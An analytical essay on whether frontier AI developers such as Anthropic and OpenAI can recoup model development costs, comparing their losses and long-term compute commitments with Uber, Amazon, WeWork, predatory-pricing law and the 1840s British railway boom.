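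Slowing down is more realistic than stopping, and Altman has moved toward that view. In a later interview that Search Engine Journal reported, he said OpenAI would be profitable much earlier if it weren't increasing its training spending so aggressively. In the formula, this lowers *g*, whereas his earlier position set the cost of the next model at zero. But *m* and *g* are connected, because a company that spends less on its next model than its rivals do will probably have a worse one and earn less from it.

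That problem disappears if every company slows at the same time, which Amodei expects to happen eventually. He told Patel that the industry's computing is growing about threefold a year and the economy can't grow nearly that fast, so spending on each new model must level off. He also argued that returns diminish, because raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's computing would allow a model only 1.4 times as large, and the money might be better spent elsewhere. Patel answered that if AI is about to become as valuable as Amodei thinks, companies will have good reason to keep reinvesting. He added that a company can charge high prices only while its model is better than the alternatives, so profits would depend on progress never stopping. Amodei thinks a small number of companies with different strengths could keep their margins anyway.

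Spending shows little sign of levelling off for now. According to Sacra, Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under existing commitments, nearly all of them for computing, in the year from October 2026. That is about 1.8 times its rate of computing spending in the third quarter. AI may also affect whether models earn back their cost by doing more of the research itself. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended filing that future models may soon speed up its progress dramatically. That could make each model cheaper to develop, but it would also make models obsolete sooner if rivals sped up too.

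### What the results for 2026 add

Anthropic's computing costs are available only as a single total, so *m* can't be calculated exactly. The total is enough, though, for a rough lower limit on the part of *m* that concerns computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $7.1 billion of revenue left after paying for all its computing, including whatever it used for research. Because research is included, the $7.1 billion understates Anthropic's gross profit on running models and is a cautious starting point.

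| Earlier period | All computing in that period | Third-quarter surplus as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | 1.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | 2.1 |

Anthropic's recent models have probably earned back what they cost to develop. Even if all of that earlier computing had gone on development, the surplus one or two quarters later would have covered it. With a delay of a year the margin is wider. The surplus for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, 3.3 times the entire computing bill for the same months of 2025. These multiples leave out researchers' pay and the share of sales that cloud partners keep. Those costs could bring the multiple below 1 with a delay of only one quarter, but they would have to be very large to do so with a delay of a year.

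OpenAI's models probably have not earned back what they cost to develop. If its 2026 revenue reaches about $35 billion and its gross margin is between 39% and 43%, its gross profit will be $14 billion to $15 billion. It spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025, so the ratio of gross profit to the previous year's research spending, *m*, would be between 0.7 and 0.8, almost the same as the year before.

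In Amodei's second model for Patel, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on training and half on inference that supports $150 billion of revenue, and makes a profit of $50 billion. In general, revenue covers all computing costs when training's share of computing is smaller than the gross margin. OpenAI failed this test in 2025, when research took 49% of its computing and its gross margin was 33%, according to Sevilla and colleagues' figures. Anthropic passed it in the second and third quarters of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing costs, above the 1.5 in Amodei's example, but it still made an operating loss because staff, marketing, partner fees and donations, which the example leaves out, took about 45% of its revenue.

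Amodei also told Patel that AI companies' profits come mostly from misjudging demand. Companies buy computing a year or two ahead, so one that underestimates demand has less computing left for research and makes a profit, while one that overestimates it makes a loss. Anthropic's second quarter fits this explanation, but its third does not, because when demand exceeded its reserved capacity, it rented more at short notice instead of cutting back on research. Underestimating demand is profitable only if a company is willing to turn customers away or do less research.

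The two companies' opposite results can't settle whether models in general pay for themselves. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its level a year earlier, and almost any development cost looks small after growth like that. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled over the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), but that was not enough for its models to pay for themselves. Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come at OpenAI's expense, since they compete for the same programmers. Together, the two companies had about $56 billion of revenue and at least $34 billion of operating losses in the first nine months of 2026.

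## When selling at a loss to grow has paid off

Uber lost billions of dollars while its sales multiplied, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, and Amazon did the same on a smaller scale. Both Uber and Amazon later became profitable. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* argued in March 2026 that AI companies were copying them by attracting users with low prices that wouldn't last. Uber's fares did rise steeply after years of cheap rides, but Amazon was still cutting prices as it became profitable.

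### How early losses can come back

Subsidised growth means using investors' money to win customers faster than a company could if its income had to cover its costs. Recoupment means winning that money back from later profits. The case for subsidised growth has three premises:

1. Spending more than it earns brings the company customers it would not otherwise have had.
2. Enough of those customers stay after the subsidy ends.
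3. Later profits, from higher prices or lower costs, repay the losses and give investors a return for waiting.

Suppose a company loses $100 to win each customer, and half of them leave when it raises its prices. It must then recover $200 from each remaining customer. If each one brings in a profit of $40 a year, that takes five years, or a little over seven if investors want a return of 10% a year. If a tenth of the remaining customers also leave every year, the company never quite earns its investors that return. Keeping customers at a profitable price therefore matters as much as winning them, but growth figures are evidence only that the company can win them.

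A service has network effects if it gets better as more people use it, which can keep customers from leaving. More drivers on Uber mean shorter waits for riders, and more riders mean less idle time for drivers. At the start neither group has much reason to join without the other, so a company may need to pay both to join. The law professors Wansley and Weinstein (2023) accept in *Venture Predation* that such subsidies can be innocent if they are temporary.

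Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time or quality by moving to a rival. They can protect a company even if its product isn't the best. The VHS video cassette beat Betamax, which was better in some respects, because more households bought VHS recorders early on. Few people wanted to buy a second machine, so film companies released more titles on VHS, and Betamax died out.

Other companies recover their losses by lowering their costs. A retailer can spread the cost of its website over more orders as it grows. A company can also learn from how customers use its service. Uber, for example, uses past trips to predict where riders will want cars. Rivals may also give up, which lets the survivor raise its prices. But the survivor gains little if new competitors can enter as soon as prices go up.

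### Uber's fares and its $32.5 billion deficit

Uber began as a website for ordering chauffeured cars at about one and a half times the price of a taxi. It changed course after two rivals, Sidecar and Lyft, let people carry passengers in their own cars. Before it listed its shares in 2019, Uber raised about $24 billion from private investors, which allowed it to charge riders less and pay drivers more. A 2014 advertisement promised rides at half the price of a taxi. In some places, a driver's total pay for a trip matched or exceeded the fare.

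The subsidies brought in customers quickly. In New York, ride-hailing apps grew from 12% of the combined taxi and ride-hailing market in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020. Uber's prospectus (2019) shows what the growth cost. Trips in the table include meal deliveries.

| Uber | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.85 billion | $7.93 billion | $11.27 billion |
| Operating loss | $3.02 billion | $4.08 billion | $3.03 billion |
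| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 79% | 51% | 27% |
| Trips | 1.82 billion | 3.74 billion | 5.22 billion |
| Operating loss per trip | $1.66 | $1.09 | $0.58 |
| Net profit or loss | −$0.37 billion | −$4.03 billion | +$1.00 billion |

Sevilla and colleagues, in their study of GPT-5, use Uber as the classic case of investors accepting early losses. They write that it built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years of net losses before its first profitable year in 2023. The size of the deficit is about right, but 2023 was more accurately Uber's first year of operating profit. Uber had already made a net profit of $997 million in 2018, when it gained $3.2 billion from giving up its South-East Asian and Russian businesses and another $2.0 billion from a rise in the value of its stake in the Chinese company Didi. Uber calculated that without the South-East Asian and Russian sales it would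 have made a net loss of $2.0 billion that year.

In 2022, by contrast, Uber's net result made its business look worse than it was. The company lost $9.1 billion that year, but its operating loss was only $1.8 billion, according to Horan (2023), a transport consultant and longstanding critic of Uber. Most of the difference came from a fall in the value of Uber's shares in other companies. Even after trying to remove such items, Horan put Uber's total losses from continuing operations above $33 billion.

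Cheap early rides account for less of Uber's $32.5 billion deficit than people usually assume. The deficit was $7.9 billion at the end of 2018, so about three-quarters of it came in the next four years, when Uber was already the largest ride-hailing company in the United States. Those years included the pandemic and about $3 billion of share-based pay triggered by Uber's stock market listing. The 2018 figure understates the earlier operating losses, though, because gains from leaving foreign markets had offset part of them.

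Uber and Lyft fares rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. Part of the increase came from the end of subsidies, but a driver shortage also raised fares in 2021, and the companies can't recoup their losses from money that goes to drivers.

Many riders and drivers had both Uber and Lyft on their phones, so Uber could not rely on them to stay. Its share of the American ride-hailing market fell from more than 90% in early 2015 to about 75% in 2023, and scandals in 2017 and 2018 sped up the loss. Uber was still able to raise prices because Lyft was also losing heavily and had public shareholders to satisfy. TechInsights' *With Q4 2023, Uber Notches Full-Year Profitability* also credits Uber's 2023 profit to selling rides and deliveries to the same customers and to nearly doubling the membership of Uber One, its subscription scheme. Members have paid for discounts, so they have a reason to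 open Uber first, and this creates a small switching cost.

Uber showed that a company can lose money for over a decade and still become profitable, but in 2023 its accumulated losses were still far from repaid. If it earned $3 billion a year from 2023, it would need nearly 11 years to offset those losses, and longer to give investors any return on their money.

### Selling a market to the competitor

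Uber also recovered some of its money by leaving markets. When two competing companies subsidise rides, both lose money, and either can end the contest by selling its business to the other for shares. The seller then gets part of the buyer's later profits, and both can stop paying for discounts.

Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and reported $2.9 billion of income from discontinued operations that year, which reduced its net loss to $370 million. In 2018 it handed its business in Russia and neighbouring countries to a joint venture with Yandex, and its South-East Asian business to Grab. When Uber listed its shares, PitchBook estimated that it owned about 15% of Didi, 23% of Grab and 38% of the Yandex taxi venture.

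The sale raised fares in Singapore. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) reported that effective fares rose by 10% to 15% after the deal and that Grab held about 80% of the market. Internal documents showed that Uber would otherwise have stayed in Singapore while it looked for a partner or another buyer. Several small companies entered after Uber left but could not attract enough riders and drivers, partly because Grab had signed exclusive agreements with taxi companies, car-rental firms and some of its drivers.

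Grab told The Edge Singapore that it had not raised fares since the deal. That could be consistent with the commission's finding that fares rose, because the commission subtracted promotions from fares and would count a cut in discounts as a price rise even if the listed fare stayed the same. The commission's measure is the relevant one for riders because it reflects what they pay.

Uber's customers worldwide booked $49.8 billion of rides, meals and freight in 2018. If prices had gone up by the same 12.5% and nobody had booked less, Uber would have earned an extra $6.2 billion a year, enough to cover its eventual deficit in a little over five years. But the authority limited what Grab could earn by raising prices. Within six months of the deal, it fined both companies, ordered Grab to keep its earlier pricing formula and commission rates, and banned Grab's exclusive agreements. An appeal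 board dismissed Uber's appeal in December 2020 (CCCS, 2021).

### Amazon's cheaper route to profit

Amazon's total losses were about a tenth of Uber's. Its accumulated deficit was $3.06 billion in the middle of 2003, according to its quarterly accounts (Amazon, 2003). Adjusted for inflation, Uber's was still more than six times as large.

In 2000, as the dot-com boom collapsed, Amazon made a net loss of $1.41 billion on sales of $2.76 billion, and its shares fell by more than 80% in about a year. But it was selling goods for more than it paid for them. Its gross profit was $656 million, or 24% of sales, up from 18% the year before. Amazon reported these figures in a letter to shareholders, along with a fall in its adjusted operating loss from 26% of sales in the last quarter of 1999 to 6% a year later. Growth helped because many of its other costs, such as running the website, did not rise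 in proportion to sales.

A year later, Amazon's next letter described a cycle it intended to repeat. Lower costs allow lower prices, lower prices increase sales, and higher sales spread fixed costs over more purchases, which allows another price cut. The results over the following months fit this description. In April 2002, Amazon (2002) reported a quarterly operating profit of $2 million, compared with a loss of $217 million a year earlier, and announced its third cut to book prices in nine months.

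Amazon made its first full-year net profit, $35 million, in 2003. Without a $36 million currency gain from a change in how it settled accounts between its subsidiaries, it would have roughly broken even. Interest on the roughly $2 billion it had borrowed was a large part of the reason it didn't earn more.

Amazon also needed less outside money because its customers paid about a month before it had to pay its suppliers. In 2003 it sold its stock about 18 times over, so goods stayed in its warehouses for roughly 20 days, and it paid suppliers after about 50. Growth was therefore partly self-financing, whereas every subsidised ride used up more of Uber's cash.

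Amazon made money by cutting its costs faster than its prices, so it did not need its rivals to close. Shoppers could switch to another website at any time, and many other booksellers survived.

### Companies that bought growth and lost it

Bird, an American electric scooter rental company, had neither Uber's network effects nor Amazon's falling costs. It launched in Santa Monica in September 2017 and was in 120 cities 14 months later. Investors valued it at $1 billion within nine months of its launch. Riders paid $1 to unlock a scooter and, at one point, 10 to 15 cents a minute. Bird left large numbers of scooters on pavements so that customers would always find one, and theft and damage cost it about a quarter of the revenue from each ride.

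Other start-ups could buy scooters like Bird's, and Lime, Scoot, Skip and Spin did. A rider with two apps would take the nearest scooter. When Bird more than doubled its price, to 39 cents a minute, it could not keep growing as fast. Wansley and Weinstein report that its investor presentation implied a net loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Bird went public in 2021 at about the valuation it had reached three years earlier, and by June 2022 its share price had fallen so far that the New York Stock Exchange warned that it might delist the company.

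Ofo and Mobike had already tried this in China with bicycles that people could unlock with a phone and leave anywhere. Both spent heavily on bikes and cheap rides. In 2018 Mobike's investors sold it to Meituan, a delivery company, and by the end of that year Ofo was struggling to refund millions of users' deposits. MoviePass failed because its heaviest users cost it far more than they paid, but it too had nothing to keep customers once it limited the service.

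WeWork, which rented out desks in shared offices, shows that driving out rivals isn't enough to make losses pay off. It opened next to competing offices and offered their tenants months of free rent. The owner of Blankspaces, a rival, said he had to cut his average monthly price per desk from $550 to $450 and then $350. Another competitor, NextSpace, couldn't raise money to fight back because investors asked why they should back it instead of WeWork. But anyone could rent an office and furnish it, and WeWork's members had short agreements, so a dominant position gave it little power to raise prices. Its private valuation reached $47 billion in 2019, but it was worth $9.5 billion at the end of its first day as a listed company in 2021.

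### When low prices break the law

Predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising prices, is illegal in the United States, but cases are very difficult to win. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must prove that the defendant priced below its own costs and had a "reasonable prospect" or "dangerous probability" of recouping its losses.

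*Recoupment, Market Power, and Predatory Pricing* (Kaplow, 2018) sets out the inference about motive that the recoupment test rests on. If a company could not have expected later profits large enough to make its losses worthwhile, it must have had some other reason for its low prices. Judges also worry that strict rules on predatory pricing would discourage ordinary price cuts.

Part of the doctrine comes from economists at the University of Chicago who doubted that the strategy could work. John McGee argued in 1958 that a predator with three-quarters of a market loses about three times as much as all its rivals together. The rivals can close until prices rise, and new companies can then join them. Later economists replied that rivals and their lenders can't see the predator's costs, so they may mistake a subsidised price for a sign of lower costs and give up, as NextSpace's potential investors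 in effect did when they declined to fund a fight against WeWork.

Few AI prices seem likely to fail the first half of the test. *Rummaging through the Bottom of Pandora's Box*, a paper on predatory pricing in the *Virginia Law and Business Review*, describes the cost standard as average variable cost, meaning the costs that rise with each unit sold, which for a model are mainly inference. Anthropic's API prices as a whole were probably above that level in the first nine months of 2026, when its usage-based sales more than covered its computing bill. Development costs don't count, even if they cause a large loss. A plan that gives heavy users usage worth several times their fee would be easier to challenge, though a court would probably look at the plan's total revenue and costs.

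Free chatbots are not clearly predatory either. Wansley and Weinstein explain that when a company serves two groups of customers, its prices are predatory only if the two groups' combined payments are below cost. Google Maps, for example, is free to users because businesses pay to advertise on it. OpenAI can increasingly make the same argument about its free chatbot.

*Rummaging through the Bottom of Pandora's Box* also argues that a company selling many products can immediately recoup its losses on one through profits on another. This matters more for Google than for OpenAI, because Google could fund cheap access to Gemini from its other businesses for as long as it liked, without waiting for rivals to leave the market. However, a court might not consider this recoupment.

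### Investors who sell before the losses come back

Wansley and Weinstein argue that the recoupment test overlooks early investors, who can profit even if the start-up never recoups its losses. In the strategy they call venture predation, a venture capital fund gives a start-up the money to sell below cost, the start-up takes over the market, and the fund sells its shares at a high price while later investors still believe the start-up will recoup its losses.

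Weinstein told Fortune (2023) that Uber "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better". Its early investors and its co-founder Travis Kalanick made large gains that did not depend on the company ever making a profit. The venture capital firm Benchmark put $9 million into Uber in 2011 and made about $5.8 billion, more than 600 times its money. Menlo Ventures invested $20 million in the next round and later sold half its shares for 93 times what it had paid for them. Kalanick sold $1.4 billion of his shares in 2018, the year before Uber went public.

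One objection is that later investors won't buy shares if they expect to lose money, and early investors who foresee this won't fund the losses. Wansley and Weinstein reply that this relies on hindsight. In 2014 the analyst Ben Thompson thought Uber was well on its way to a monopoly because riders would not bother to compare apps each time they needed a car. Monopoly profits are so large that even a small chance of them can justify a high share price. Uber might have come closer to a monopoly if scandals had not damaged its brand.

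The reply works, but it makes Wansley and Weinstein's proposal to change the law less urgent in some cases. If later investors have good reason to expect recoupment, a court could find it likely under the existing test. The test misses a predator only when investors are mistaken, and then much of the loss falls on them. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, put more than $20 billion into WeWork through investments and loans and lost most of it. Competitors that closed in the meantime still suffered, as did their staff, and customers lost whatever those competitors would have developed. Wansley and Weinstein would prefer to drop the recoupment test altogether. As a compromise, they suggest letting the plaintiff meet it by proving that investors bought shares believing the company would recoup its losses.

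Wansley and Weinstein accept that many start-ups sell below cost for innocent reasons, such as attracting enough users to test a product. They classify prices as predatory only if a company aims them at particular competitors and keeps them up for years. Uber targeted Lyft by creating fake Lyft accounts to find out what nearby drivers were earning, and by tracking which of its own drivers also worked for Lyft so that it could offer them bonuses. Wansley and Weinstein also accept that private equity funds or rich individuals could finance predatory pricing, but think venture capital suits the strategy best because its investors expect most of their companies to fail and a few to grow enormously.

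Investors in AI companies can also sell their shares early, whether or not anyone intends to drive out a competitor. A large gain for an early investor in OpenAI or Anthropic would show that someone was willing to pay more for the shares. It would not be evidence that the company's models had repaid their cost, just as Benchmark's gain was not evidence about Uber's fares.

### AI losses beside Uber's and Amazon's

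OpenAI lost far more relative to its revenue than these companies did at a similar size. The table shows each company's highest loss as a share of revenue among the years covered here. It also includes a second year each for OpenAI and Uber, in which their revenues were similar. Lyft's 2018 revenue comes from Fortune (2019).

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue | Kind of figure |
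|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.70 billion | $8.78 billion | 237% | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | 160% | Audited, leaked |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $1.67 billion | 35% | Filed, unaudited |
| Uber, 2016 | $3.85 billion | $3.02 billion | 79% | Audited, filed |
| Uber, 2018 | $11.27 billion | $3.03 billion | 27% | Audited, filed |
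| Lyft, 2018 | $2.2 billion | $0.98 billion | about 45% | Filed; revenue from press |
| Amazon, 2000 | $2.76 billion | $1.41 billion (net loss) | 51% (net loss) | Filed |

Amazon's figure is a net loss, which includes interest, so its operating loss would be a smaller share of revenue. Very young companies can also have far higher ratios than any in the table because they have hardly any revenue. Uber's operating loss was already $644 million in 2014, when it was much smaller. The fairest comparison is therefore between companies with similar revenue. OpenAI in 2025 and Uber in 2018 had about the same revenue, and OpenAI's loss was six times as large a share of it.

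Uber's ratio would also look better if Uber counted revenue the way Amazon does. Amazon counts the full price of the goods it sells from its own stock, while Uber's revenue is mostly what remains after it has paid the driver. Uber's 2016 loss was 79% of its revenue but only 16% of what customers booked. Uber could have covered that loss by raising prices 16%, if it had lost no riders and kept all the extra money. If they had lost no customers, OpenAI would have needed to charge 2.6 times as much to cover its 2025 loss, and Anthropic about 3% more to cover its loss in the third quarter of 2026.

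The causes of the losses also differed. Uber's gross margin in 2016 was almost the same as OpenAI's in 2025, at 42% and 43%. But Uber spent another 64% of its revenue on marketing, operations and support, much of it to keep riders and drivers on the app. Without research and development spending, Uber would still have had a loss equal to 56% of its revenue, compared with 13% for OpenAI. By Uber's own measure, its ride and meal business had a contribution margin of −24% in 2016 and did not break even until 2017.

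Uber lost money mostly because it kept its prices low to compete with other cheap services. Once its rivals stopped discounting, Uber could stop too, and its loss shrank without any change to the product. OpenAI could also raise its prices, but most of its loss would remain unless it spent less on new models or grew much larger. It would therefore gain more from an end to the race to build better models than from an end to price competition.

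Uber did have one expense like that of developing a new AI model. It spent more than $2.5 billion trying to develop self-driving cars, which Kalanick called "existential" for the company, and then abandoned the project. Uber could keep its riders because its existing service didn't depend on self-driving cars, whereas an AI company that gave up on its next model would soon be selling an outdated product.

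### Which sources of recoupment AI companies have

Scale is the most promising way for AI companies to turn early losses into profit, because more customers can share the fixed cost of developing a model. Anthropic's results in 2026 look somewhat like Amazon's in 2002, since it cut some prices while its revenue kept growing and reported an adjusted profit. But Amazon did not have to rebuild its website and warehouses every few months to keep its customers. If development costs grow as fast as revenue, growth won't produce the savings that let Amazon keep cutting prices. Scale also saves less on inference than on development, because once a chip is running full batches of requests, more customers don't lower its cost per request.

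Chatbots have weak network effects. One person's use of ChatGPT doesn't directly improve it for another, much as a new WeWork member in Indonesia didn't benefit a member in Texas. Advertising is an exception, since a chatbot with more users is worth more to advertisers, and their payments can fund a better free service. Software makers may also write tools for the most popular models first, which would help the leader, though a tool that works with one model can often work with several.

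Switching costs depend on the customer. A developer who uses a model through an API can sometimes move to another with small changes to the software, and many already use more than one. Switching would be harder for a company that has built its procedures around one model's behaviour, or for a person whose chatbot has stored years of notes about them. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that switching costs would rise if models could keep learning while they work, since a model that had learned one customer's business would be hard to replace. They also think that contracts with large organisations are becoming harder to leave. Both expectations are reasonable, but Thompson's 2014 expectation that riders would stay with the app they knew was also reasonable, and it proved wrong.

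Companies can also learn from how customers use their products. A coding agent's developer can see which changes programmers keep or reject, and could use this data to train a better model where customers allow it. Every large developer has some data like this, so it gives an advantage only to a company that has much more of it than its rivals or uses it better.

The exit of rivals will probably help AI companies least. Google can pay for its models out of other profits, so losses on AI alone would not force it to leave. Open-weight models make McGee's argument about re-entry stronger than it was for oil or taxis. If the developer of an open-weight model goes bankrupt, the weights stay available for download, and any company with suitable chips can start selling the model again as soon as prices rise. That would limit what the makers of equally capable proprietary models could charge. Exit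 would help more at the frontier, where no open model is as good and only a few companies can afford to compete. Sevilla and colleagues point out that companies in such markets often make high profits because customers have few alternatives. But if only a few companies were left because they had bought their rivals, the Singapore case suggests that a regulator might limit their prices.

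## Long-term spending commitments and earlier building booms

Uber cut its losses partly by ending discounts, which a company can do within weeks. AI companies can't cut their computing bills that quickly, because they have signed contracts that run for up to two decades. British railway investors made similar long-term commitments in the 1840s, and American telecoms companies did so in the late 1990s. Many of them lost heavily on networks that the public went on using for decades.

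### How a commitment fixes a cost

A company that rents chips by the hour pays less when demand falls, but one with a compute commitment must pay an agreed minimum even if its customers leave.

Anthropic has made such commitments to three cloud companies, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
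|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This leaves Microsoft with the risk of building too slowly and Anthropic with the risk of too little customer demand for what Microsoft builds.

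### How much the companies have promised

The three minimums make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion of commitments in Anthropic's November 2 filing. Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion of the total before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, and nearly all the rest by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from an amendment eight days later: $900.9 billion in total, including $451.6 billion before 2031 and $70.7 billion within the year.

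At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, consisting of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. That would cover the first year's commitments about twice over. Its $13.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet earned would cover only a fifth of them. The rest must come from savings, new investors or customers, who can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has been offering large customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum commitments, but contracted revenue rose by only $3 billion in the third quarter.

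The payments are harder to cover after the first 12 months. About $378 billion falls due over the following three and a quarter years, to the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. Computing cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. At that ratio, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to support the payments, roughly two and a half times its run rate in November. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes cites a projection of up to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. Anthropic could therefore support the payments if it met optimistic forecasts, but it has little room to fall short of them.

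Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to avoid.

OpenAI publishes no equivalent total. The *Financial Times* obtained a July 2026 presentation in which the company planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. This was 43% more than the target OpenAI had given investors in February, though the two figures may not cover the same things (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In the same presentation, OpenAI expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year.

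The $856 billion is a plan, and OpenAI could still cut the part for which it has not signed contracts. Anthropic's $447.5 billion covers only contracts already signed, so its actual spending to 2030 could be higher. OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion in cash, down from the $305 billion it had forecast in May, even though its planned spending had risen. Stan attributes the lower figure to partners, who are paying for much of the construction.

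### What a shortfall does to profit

Suppose a company expects revenue of 100 next year. The computing needed to meet that demand costs 60 under a long contract, and the company's other costs are fixed at 25, so it expects a profit of 15. Computing rented at short notice costs 50% more. The table compares three ways of buying computing.

| Revenue next year | Profit if it commits to enough for 100 | Profit if it commits to enough for 120 | Profit if it rents everything at short notice |
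|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −35 | −47 | −20 |
| 80 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| 100 | 15 | 3 | −15 |
| 120 | 17 | 23 | −13 |

With the smaller commitment, a 20% shortfall in revenue turns a profit of 15 into a loss of 5, because no cost falls with revenue. If the company could buy computing at the contract price without a commitment, the same shortfall would cut its computing bill by 12 and leave it a profit of 7.

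Companies commit because no supplier offers those terms. Renting everything at short notice loses money at all four levels of demand, and it does better than the smaller commitment only if revenue falls by more than a third.

If a price war forced the company to cut its prices by 20% and its customers used the same amount, revenue would fall from 100 to 80. The company would still need as much computing, so flexible contracts wouldn't help. Under a fixed commitment, losing customers would do as much damage as cutting prices, because the company would still have to pay for computing it no longer needed.

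An AI company can still switch idle machines to research. Kahn puts Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research. The research figure must include some staff pay or other non-computing costs, since it is larger than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the period. If those figures are roughly right, research already takes much of Anthropic's computing and could use more. But research brings in no revenue until it produces a better model, and the company must still pay its supplier on time.

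### The cost of buying too little

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei described the opposite risk, that customers may go to competitors if Anthropic buys too little computing power. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its suppliers if growth is slower than expected.

If its forecasts are sound, a company that plans this way will run short of computing much more often than it will have too much. Anthropic ran short in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. A premium of only 13% over the price of a long contract would account for about $570 million of that spending, which matches its whole operating loss.

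A company can also run short of computing capacity after signing enough contracts. Rolfes distinguishes between capacity that a company has contracted for and capacity that has permits, electricity and working machines. If a data centre opens late, the AI company has to limit its customers' use, turn away new customers or rent elsewhere at a higher price. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

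### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Several of the companies that sell computing to OpenAI and Anthropic also own part of them or lend to them. The arrangements take different forms:

- **Shares.** Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but ended up with a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Cloud companies supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May 2026, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part.
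- **Loans.** Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It also offers a credit facility that opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing, as capefearadvisors found in Amazon's own accounts.
- **Deferred rent.** The chip company Broadcom provides $42 billion of notes that pay Anthropic's chip rent. The notes charge 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.
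- **Guarantees.** Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI is leasing, which helps OpenAI get better terms, 虎嗅 reports.

Critics call this circular financing because the money returns to the company that supplied it. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit, but it has $4 billion less cash than before and owns $10 billion of shares. In effect, it has exchanged chips for shares. The exchange was worthwhile if the AI company later earns enough from its own customers. If it fails, the chip maker has lost the $4 billion it spent making the chips and never realizes the $6 billion profit it reported.

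Supplier finance is an old, common practice. Car makers lend to car buyers, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines pay for planes. This does little harm when the buyer could have paid from its own income and the financing only changes when it pays. But the financing overstates demand when an order depends on it, because other investors treat the order as evidence that customers want the product.

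By this test, Anthropic's purchases in 2026 look ordinary, because its customers paid it more than it spent on computing. OpenAI's purchases in 2025 look worse. It paid Microsoft more than it took in as revenue, so it covered part of its computing bill with investors' money, some of which came from suppliers. The test can't yet be applied to commitments for the 2030s, because the revenue that should pay for them doesn't exist.

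Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so it can hold the money back if outside customers don't appear. Nvidia's guarantee, by contrast, would require Nvidia to pay if OpenAI couldn't, which is also when OpenAI would stop buying chips.

By 2000, Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees so that they could buy its products. One of them, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent had recorded sales to companies that never attracted the customers they expected, including some that were part of the fibre-optic boom.

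### Britain's railways in the 1840s

British railway share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845. Promoters proposed hundreds of new lines, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of track. Companies spent about £44 million on construction in 1847 alone, roughly 7% of national income. They never built about a third of the approved lines.

Investors bought railway shares by paying a deposit, often a tenth of the price, and promising to pay the rest in instalments when the company called for them. Compute commitments create a similar obligation to pay later. People who had bought shares in 1845 owed money until the end of the decade, and many sold their other shares to pay, which pushed prices down further. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

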